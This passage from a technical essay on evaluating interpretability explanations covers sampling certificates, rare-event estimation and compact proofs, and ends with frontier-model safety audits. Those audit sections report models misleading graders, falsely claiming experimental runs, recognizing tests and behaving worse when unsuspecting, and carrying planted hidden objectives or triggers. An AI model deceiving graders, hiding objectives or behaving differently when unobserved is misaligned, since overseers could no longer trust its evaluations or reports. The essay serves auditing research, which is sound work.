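In two cases from Asiaee's experiments, this directed sampling needed more samples than ordinary random sampling. In the first, an explanation failed about 45 percent of the time, and the task was to show that its fidelity was below 70 percent. Random sampling took a median of 88 samples, and sampling guided by earlier failures took 118. In the second, fidelity was about 92 percent, and the task was to certify that it exceeded 90 percent. Random sampling took a median of 1,217 samples, and directed sampling took 3,800. Directed sampling should help more when failures are rare,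 but the failure-finding experiment didn't cover that case.

### The same explanation under different interventions

Asiaee first applied the method to a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The explanations were smaller networks, made by reducing one layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer. In each trial, the tester took two images and swapped each remaining unit's activation between them with probability p, making the matching change in the original network. Fidelity was the share of trials in which the two networks then gave the same answer.

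| How the layer shrank to 256 units | Fidelity, p = 0.5 | Fidelity, p = 0.1 | Samples to certify 90% at p = 0.1: Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 69% | 99% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units | 56% | 98% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing units at random | 52% | 95% | 3,549 | 249 |

All three explanations are certified at 90 percent fidelity when p = 0.1, but all fall far short when p = 0.5. The networks are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the interventions the tester declared.

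How disagreement was measured also mattered, but only for the more severe swaps. For p up to 0.2, Asiaee found no detectable difference between counting changed answers and measuring how far the output probabilities moved. At p = 0.5, counting changed answers gave a fidelity of 67 percent and a capped version of KL divergence gave 58 percent, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

The other application was the Mary-and-John task (IOI) in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads. Asiaee ran the model on an altered prompt, restored the circuit's activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original preference for the correct name came back:

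recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered),

where each term is a logit difference. The circuits recovered 96 to 97 percent on average. With betting, 102 to 118 samples were enough to certify 90 percent recovery, and 357 to 1,545 were enough for 95 percent. With the Hoeffding version, no circuit reached the 95 percent certificate within 2,000 samples.

Even the circuit with only three name movers recovered 96 percent, far above the 22 and 50 percent that Variengien found for the full circuit with causal scrubbing. The two tests measure different things. The restored activations come from a run of the intact network, so they already contain the answer. High recovery shows that the answer passes through these heads, but not that the circuit can compute it.

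The statistics also require the score to have upper and lower limits, so Asiaee counts recovery above 100 percent as 100 and below zero as zero. A circuit that overshoots by a factor of three on every sentence would therefore get a perfect score. Such overshooting is plausible, since Miller and colleagues found a median well above 100 percent in one version of their IOI test. Asiaee says that CIF certifies a number for a chosen measure and distribution, and can't show that the measure captures the mechanism.

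### When deployment differs from the test

More samples make θ̂ a better estimate of θ, but θ is still an average over the declared distributions. If those distributions differ from the conditions that matter later, even a precise estimate can mislead.

Some guarantee survives if the difference is limited. Suppose no input is more than c times as common in deployment as it was in the test distribution. Then

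failure rate in deployment ≤ c × failure rate in the test.

After 10,000 samples without a failure, the limit on the test failure rate is 0.03 percent. If c is 100, the limit for deployment is 3 percent. Once c reaches about 3,300, the limit is 100 percent and therefore useless. An attacker who knows a one-in-a-million trigger can include it in every request, which makes c at least a million.

Extra samples don't help if the test distribution never produces the inputs or activations that would expose the failure. A million ordinary examples would be no better than ten at revealing the XOR leak described earlier, because the two supposedly irrelevant parts are equal in every ordinary example.

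Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. Their concern is a model that behaves well in training but looks for signs of deployment and behaves differently when it finds them. A broad distribution would include those signs, however rarely. The tester would also need a very strict definition of catastrophe, because a harmless model might otherwise meet it by accident on such varied inputs. But spreading the probability over more inputs makes each dangerous input rarer, so this only helps if the tester can detect events too rare for ordinary sampling.

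### Searching for failures

A tester can instead search for a failure directly, by adjusting the input or the replacement to make the explanation look as bad as possible. Anyone can confirm a failure found this way by running the network, but if the search finds nothing, the tester learns only that this search didn't work. The adversarial tests of circuits and weights described earlier showed how much the result can depend on the amount of searching. Wu and Hilton also note that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others.

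Search is still the easiest of these approaches to apply to large models. Red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, needs no explanation of the model's internals and works on full-sized language models.

A search can also provide an estimate of how common failures are, using importance weights again. If p(x) is an input's probability in the declared distribution and q(x) is its probability under the search, then

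P(failure) = E[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[x causes a failure] ], with x drawn from q.

Suppose 2 percent of the inputs from the search cause failures, and the search makes each of those inputs 20,000 times more common than in normal use. The estimated failure rate in normal use is then 0.02/20,000, or one in a million. The method works only if the tester can calculate each input's probability both under the search and in normal use. If the search misses every failure, the estimate is zero.

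### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton compared such estimates with a method that doesn't have to find a failure. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, while the events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton got the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind.

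The alternative method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), builds synthetic activations:

1. Record the model's final activation on many ordinary inputs.
2. Split each activation into the part along a direction that favors the rare token and a remainder, chosen so that the two are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder. About 65,000 recorded activations give 4.3 billion combinations.
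4. Calculate the share of combinations that would make the rare token the top choice.

QLD treats the two parts as independent, much as the simplest recipes for composed activations do. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so some combinations may be ones the network would never produce.

Importance sampling was the most accurate in these experiments, followed by QLD, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still wanted methods like QLD because searching for an input that produces a given output can be hopeless in principle. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But treating the hash as random makes that output's probability easy to estimate. More generally, cryptographic constructions can hide triggers from efficient testing if the mathematical problems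 they rely on are hard to solve.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs as Wu and Hilton, who had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly to deal with estimates of zero. A real tester wouldn't know those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens, because its search had found no examples. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

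Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts with activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones and keeps those that come closest to making the rare token the top choice. It then creates varied copies of these and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of seven thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. The method doesn't need to produce a one-in-ten-million event in a single draw, but its accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches real activations.

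The new method had less overall bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because most of its errors were overestimates. In a safety test, an overestimate leads to extra investigation, while an underestimate may let a dangerous model through.

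These estimates have no guarantee like the 3/n limit when they rely on a fitted distribution or on independence. The experiments also covered only single-token outputs from models with at most four layers, while the failures that matter in large models usually involve long answers or sequences of actions. Parulekar and Liu say that Angell and colleagues (2026) have made progress on longer answers by steering a model toward harmful completions and then weighting the results. Their method estimates how often repeated sampling from one fixed prompt would produce harm, so it doesn't address which prompts are dangerous.

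### Competing with sampling

Wu and Hilton's paper came from the Alignment Research Center, which wants to replace sampling with calculations based on a network's structure. *Competing with sampling*, the center's 2025 research plan, gives an example. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A tester could estimate this with roughly three million samples by measuring each condition separately, whereas direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸. But this estimate depends on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

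The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, roughly no larger than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The algorithm must work from the network's structure instead of assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical. The explanation would be in a formal language and might be as incomprehensible to people as the network. Most interpretability research aims for explanations that people can understand, whereas this one only has to be usable by the algorithm.

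*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a network with random, untrained weights without running any inputs. The method starts with a formula for the distribution of inputs and approximates the means, variances and higher-order relationships of the activations layer by layer. In tests on networks 256 units wide, its best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

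The advantage was particularly clear for rare events. The method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually have contained no examples of such an event.

The theorem behind these results guarantees a small squared error on average over random weights, for wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. It gives no guarantee for a particular trained network, whose weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues expect that analyzing trained networks will require information about how training produced the weights. By the end of 2025, the center had made partial progress on networks with two layers, only one of which was trained. It has since launched a public contest to improve its methods, but the contest also uses random networks.

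*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Training would also reward any change that lowers the estimate without lowering the real risk, so the estimator would have to stay accurate while the model is trained against it.

### Proving a limit on errors

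A proof can cover every input in a stated distribution without depending on which ones happen to be sampled. The most direct proof runs the network on all of them, which is impossible for most tasks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to shorten the proof.

In one study, researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. According to the researchers' explanation, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number, then copies the number with the most attention. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison.

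| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and extends the result to the rest | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Uses more of the explanation to avoid checking each combination | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most damaging values, whereas resampling replaces it with random activations. A poor explanation leaves more to this worst-case assumption, which weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this among proofs of similar length, where models that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for both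 accuracy and simplicity.

Even a proof can allow rare failures. A guarantee of 95.31 percent accuracy permits errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a trigger could be among them. To rule out a trigger, the proof has to guarantee correct behavior on every input, or at least on every input where an error would be dangerous.

The main obstacle to larger models is that pessimistic assumptions build up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how this happens in a network with many layers. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

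εₗ ≤ K · εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l),

where K is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error of a single layer. Real errors often partly cancel, but the proof can't use that without an explanation of why they cancel.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand. It derives a proof from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but describes several layers with one shared set of features. In its main experiments, on a language model with 33 million parameters, the method could give a meaningful limit for a single MLP layer, but the limit for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything.

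Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of how errors typically combine. This could make the numbers useful for larger networks, but the result would no longer be a proof. The typical case might be especially misleading for a network with a hidden trigger.

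## Interpretability evidence in safety audits of frontier models

Nobody can yet prove useful limits on the errors of a full-sized language model, but developers still have to decide whether to release one. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published several safety audits that used evidence about a model's internals.

Redwood Research hoped for uses like this when it introduced causal scrubbing. Three of its proposals involved explanations that people could understand: checking researchers' explanations, searching automatically for explanations that score well, and training models to write them. Researchers have tried all three in some form. They have scrubbed explanations of small networks and written programs that search for circuits. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) come closest to the third proposal, although their training rewards reconstruction rather than a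 good scrubbing score.

Redwood's more ambitious proposals didn't require anyone to understand the explanation. One aimed to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to protect different goals. A program would compare explanations of a strong, untrusted model and a weak, trusted one, and differences in their structure might show that the models act alike for different reasons. Redwood also hoped that an improved version of causal scrubbing could be used to evaluate arguments that a model will misbehave in situations too rare for random sampling to find. The closest work to this second proposal, by the Alignment Research Center, has mostly dealt with small networks.

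Anthropic's audits work differently. Investigators read a model's internals to form a hypothesis and then check it in some other way.

### What investigators found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, describes several of these investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later added details.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote that their mother was sleeping in the next room while they drank vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions of its activations already mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the vodka came up. An SAE feature for Russia became active at the same word, and the model still replied in Russian when the investigators changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different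 language, the descriptions named the language long before the model switched to it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

This suggested that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with responses in the original language. The investigators later found such data. This case has the best support of all the cases, because the search could easily have found nothing. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would show how much of the behavior they caused.

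In another test, the investigators rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user that the answer was 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had lied deliberately. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, pointed instead to an answer ending in 91 that the model had worked out while reading the question. This influenced its reply more than the tool's result did.

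Deception appeared in the NLA descriptions at the misreported answer but not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned it. The graph is good evidence that the earlier calculation influenced the answer, but the evidence against an intention to deceive is weaker because it depends on the descriptions being complete.

The investigators also traced a failure in which the model repeatedly calculated a triangle's area as 24 but then wrote 48. An attribution graph led back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. This was consistent with the training record, because a labeling error had caused training to reward 48.

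The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes a case with less support. The model used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then included the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA descriptions described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, a motive that did not appear in the model's written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of grader awareness in Opus 4.6 with the even-number experiment described earlier. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description led to more odd answers, which suggests that an NLA can pick up information about rewards that a model uses. However, the experiment involved a different model and task, so it can't confirm the motive in the macro case.

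The even-number experiment also used a random vector as a control for its edit, which may be too easy a comparison. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested small language models on multiple-choice questions after telling them that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their answers.

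Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that recorded which option the expert had chosen, then tested whether changing it affected the explanation. In one model it had a clearly larger effect than a matched random direction. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. The relevant quantity is therefore

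specificity = effect of the real edit − effect of the matched control.

For the even-number experiment, a matched control would change an unrelated word in the same descriptions, rebuild the activations in the same way, and steer with the same strength.

### An audit with a known answer

Auditors of a real model don't know in advance what there is to find, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden objective. The objective was to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model's training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

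An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, used the tools it had, and wrote a report. To succeed, the report had to show that the model knew its odd behaviors exploited reward-model biases. Reports that only described the behaviors, such as the model's references to chocolate, did not count as successes.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
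|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the hidden objective | No reliable improvement |
| All stages of training | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| First stage only, including the invented documents | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

In the last condition, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did worse when all the data was available, because they mostly searched data from the later stages of training. How well an audit works therefore depends partly on where the auditor expects to find a problem.

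The result without training data is the most relevant to outside auditors, who may not have access to that data. Earlier tools had not reliably succeeded without it. But the comparison with SAEs isn't entirely even, because the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model. Although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on generic text, the verbalizer's weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. When a description named the study, the information might have come from those weights instead of the activation.

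There is some evidence against this. NLAs trained at a later layer named individual biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias, which suggests that the content of the activation matters. A direct check would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the verbalizer still mentioned the Oxford study, the agent would have found the right answer by reading a description that was wrong about the activation.

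The scoring may also have favored the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier rubric undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they extended it to give such evidence more credit. NLAs helped agents identify the objective, but they didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model may recognize generated inputs as tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves differently on those inputs, the results show little about its behavior in ordinary use, and more samples only give a more precise estimate of its behavior under testing.

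A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 was better at telling tests from real use when asked. It identified which of two conversations was a test 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for Opus 4.5, and recognized a single test conversation 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent.

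Another outside tester, Apollo Research, found no serious misalignment in early versions of Opus 4.6 but observed that the model often mentioned evaluation. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

To look for awareness that the model doesn't mention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and had a language model read the NLA's descriptions of them. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. This rule makes the result sensitive to rare mistakes. If the chance of wrongly flagging a description is e, and mistakes are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging the response is

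1 − (1 − e)⁵⁰.

An error rate of only 0.1 percent per description would wrongly flag 4.9 percent of responses. With 100 tokens, it would flag 9.5 percent.

The baseline was 50 transcripts of real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The method flagged two of them (4 percent), both about designing evaluations. Measured awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. With only 50 transcripts, the true baseline could be as high as about 14 percent, so results slightly above 5 percent aren't clearly different from the baseline.

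Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. On six evaluations, the measure rose when they pushed activations toward a direction associated with testing and fell when they pushed away from it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had made in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

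These checks support using the measure for comparisons, but each result has an alternative explanation. Pushing activations toward "testing" changes the same activations that the NLA reads, so the descriptions might change even if the model's beliefs didn't. Rewriting an exam question also removes exam-like wording, and the NLA may have been describing only that wording. The grader was supposed to ignore descriptions of format alone, and it agreed with human judgments on 97 percent of 186 examples.

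The measure also missed awareness that the model stated in writing. One evaluation gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test, but the NLA measure was lower than the rate of these statements. Even the descriptions of neighboring tokens didn't mention a test. An NLA's descriptions can therefore omit something the model is writing about at that moment.

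### Whether awareness changes behavior

Anthropic suppressed several directions associated with evaluation to test the effect on behavior. As controls, it used directions made in the same way from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Eftekharizadeh's experiment illustrates why these are better controls than random vectors. Suppressing one of the evaluation directions made Opus 4.6 moderately more likely to misbehave, mostly by cooperating with harmful requests and instructions. Suppressing the other evaluation directions or the controls had much smaller effects.

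Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, in which case ordinary evaluations make it look safer than it is. Or suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognizes attempted misuse, and it may be equally suspicious of a real attempt. Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the second explanation shouldn't be very hard to test. One way would be to check whether the same direction is equally active on real misuse attempts, and whether suppressing it there has the same effect.

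Behavior hardly changed on other evaluations. Blackmail and research sabotage remained near zero, and scores on a test of biology knowledge didn't rise, though they might have if the model had been hiding its abilities. But these results don't show how the model would act if it believed the situation was real. On the blackmail evaluation, suppression nearly eliminated statements about being tested, but the rate of unspoken awareness stayed fairly high.

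Believing that it is being tested doesn't always improve a model's behavior either. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude-based investigator that used an NLA to examine transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some of them, the model apparently believed that its environment was fake and that someone was giving it an opportunity to do something unauthorized, and it did so anyway.

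Other findings concerned honesty. In a conversation without tools for running code, an early version of the model claimed that one game strategy had won "in my runs". The transcript proves that the claim was false, but the evidence that the model knew this comes from NLA descriptions, one of which mentioned "inventing a narrative" about an experiment. Anthropic had people review the flagged behaviors but doesn't report intervening on the activations in these cases. The investigator mostly read flagged transcripts, so the findings don't show how common such behavior is. Anthropic didn't consider any of the findings a sign of significant misalignment.

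### What kind of claim the evidence supports

Safety claims about a model's internals range from modest to sweeping, and tests based on sampling support the modest ones much better.

| Claim | What a test has to show | Closest evidence from the audits |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is present | A specific change to it has the predicted effect, beyond that of a matched control | The precomputed 491, the "penalty" edit |
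| It is sufficient for a behavior on stated inputs | The behavior survives when everything else varies | None of these cases |
| No other mechanism matters | No permitted change elsewhere affects the behavior | The absence of signs of deception |
| The model has no hidden objective | No input in actual use would reveal one | Clean audits, planted objectives |

The audits have produced good evidence that particular information or mechanisms are present. The language case is convincing because several methods agreed and the explanation led auditors to faulty data. But as Eftekharizadeh emphasizes, showing that information is present doesn't show that the model uses it as the explanation describes.

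Showing that a mechanism is sufficient would require resampling everything else, as Redwood did with induction heads. The steering experiments on Opus 4.6 left the rest of the model intact. They show that an edit can influence an answer, but other parts of the model may do most of the computation that produces it.

Claims that no other mechanism matters are even harder to establish, and auditors often make them implicitly, for example by saying that "the model wasn't trying to deceive the user." In another example, Anthropic suspected that Opus 4.6's stated reasons for refusing to help with AI safety research might be a cover story, but found no features related to concealment beyond those already active on the request. This is evidence against a cover story only to the extent that the SAE would have detected one. Causal scrubbing tests such claims directly, and has revealed substantial gaps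 in explanations of much smaller networks.

The claim that a model has no hidden objective covers every mechanism and every input, including rare triggers that ordinary sampling is unlikely to find. Planted objectives can help here by showing how often auditors catch one. Suppose that before the audit the probability of a hidden objective is q, that auditors find such objectives with probability s, and that they never raise false alarms. After a clean audit, the probability is

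q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)].

If q is 10 percent, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 9 percent when s is 10 percent, to 5 percent when s is 50 percent, and to 1 percent when s is 90 percent. The value of a clean audit therefore depends on the success rate for objectives like those the model might really have. A planted objective may be unusually easy to find if its training data describes it in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior, and that an NLA might then miss it.

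Anthropic's safety case draws on more than model internals. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 combines prior expectations about the model, the results of the alignment assessment, and an argument that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment. Another Anthropic risk report lists exercises with deliberately altered models and exploratory interpretability among the support for that last argument. Behavior can still outweigh this evidence. In its September system card, for example, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

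### Can a successful audit replace a test of faithfulness?

Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most important failures. Shlegeris proposed measuring whether explanations help with practical tasks instead of whether they are faithful. The audits give this view some support. NLA descriptions contain many false claims, but they led investigators to faulty training data and helped agents find a planted objective. If investigators check every lead by another method, a wrong description wastes some of their time but doesn't have to mislead them. Practical tasks also let researchers compare explanations with methods that don't use model internals. In the benchmark, searching the right data worked well without an NLA.

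The counterargument is that practical success can be measured only when someone can find out the right answer. Investigators could search the training data for faulty examples, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A tool could also succeed for the wrong reason. The NLA, for example, might have drawn on the verbalizer's memory. It could then fail on a model whose hidden objective is absent from that memory or is something the verbalizer can't describe.

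A tool's success in audits seems enough to justify using it to look for problems. It is much weaker support for claiming that a problem is absent, because the report is clean both when the model is safe and when the tool misses the problem. To make that claim, auditors need to know how often the tool misses problems, including objectives that nobody has described in the training data, and whether the model behaves the same when it can't tell that it is being tested.
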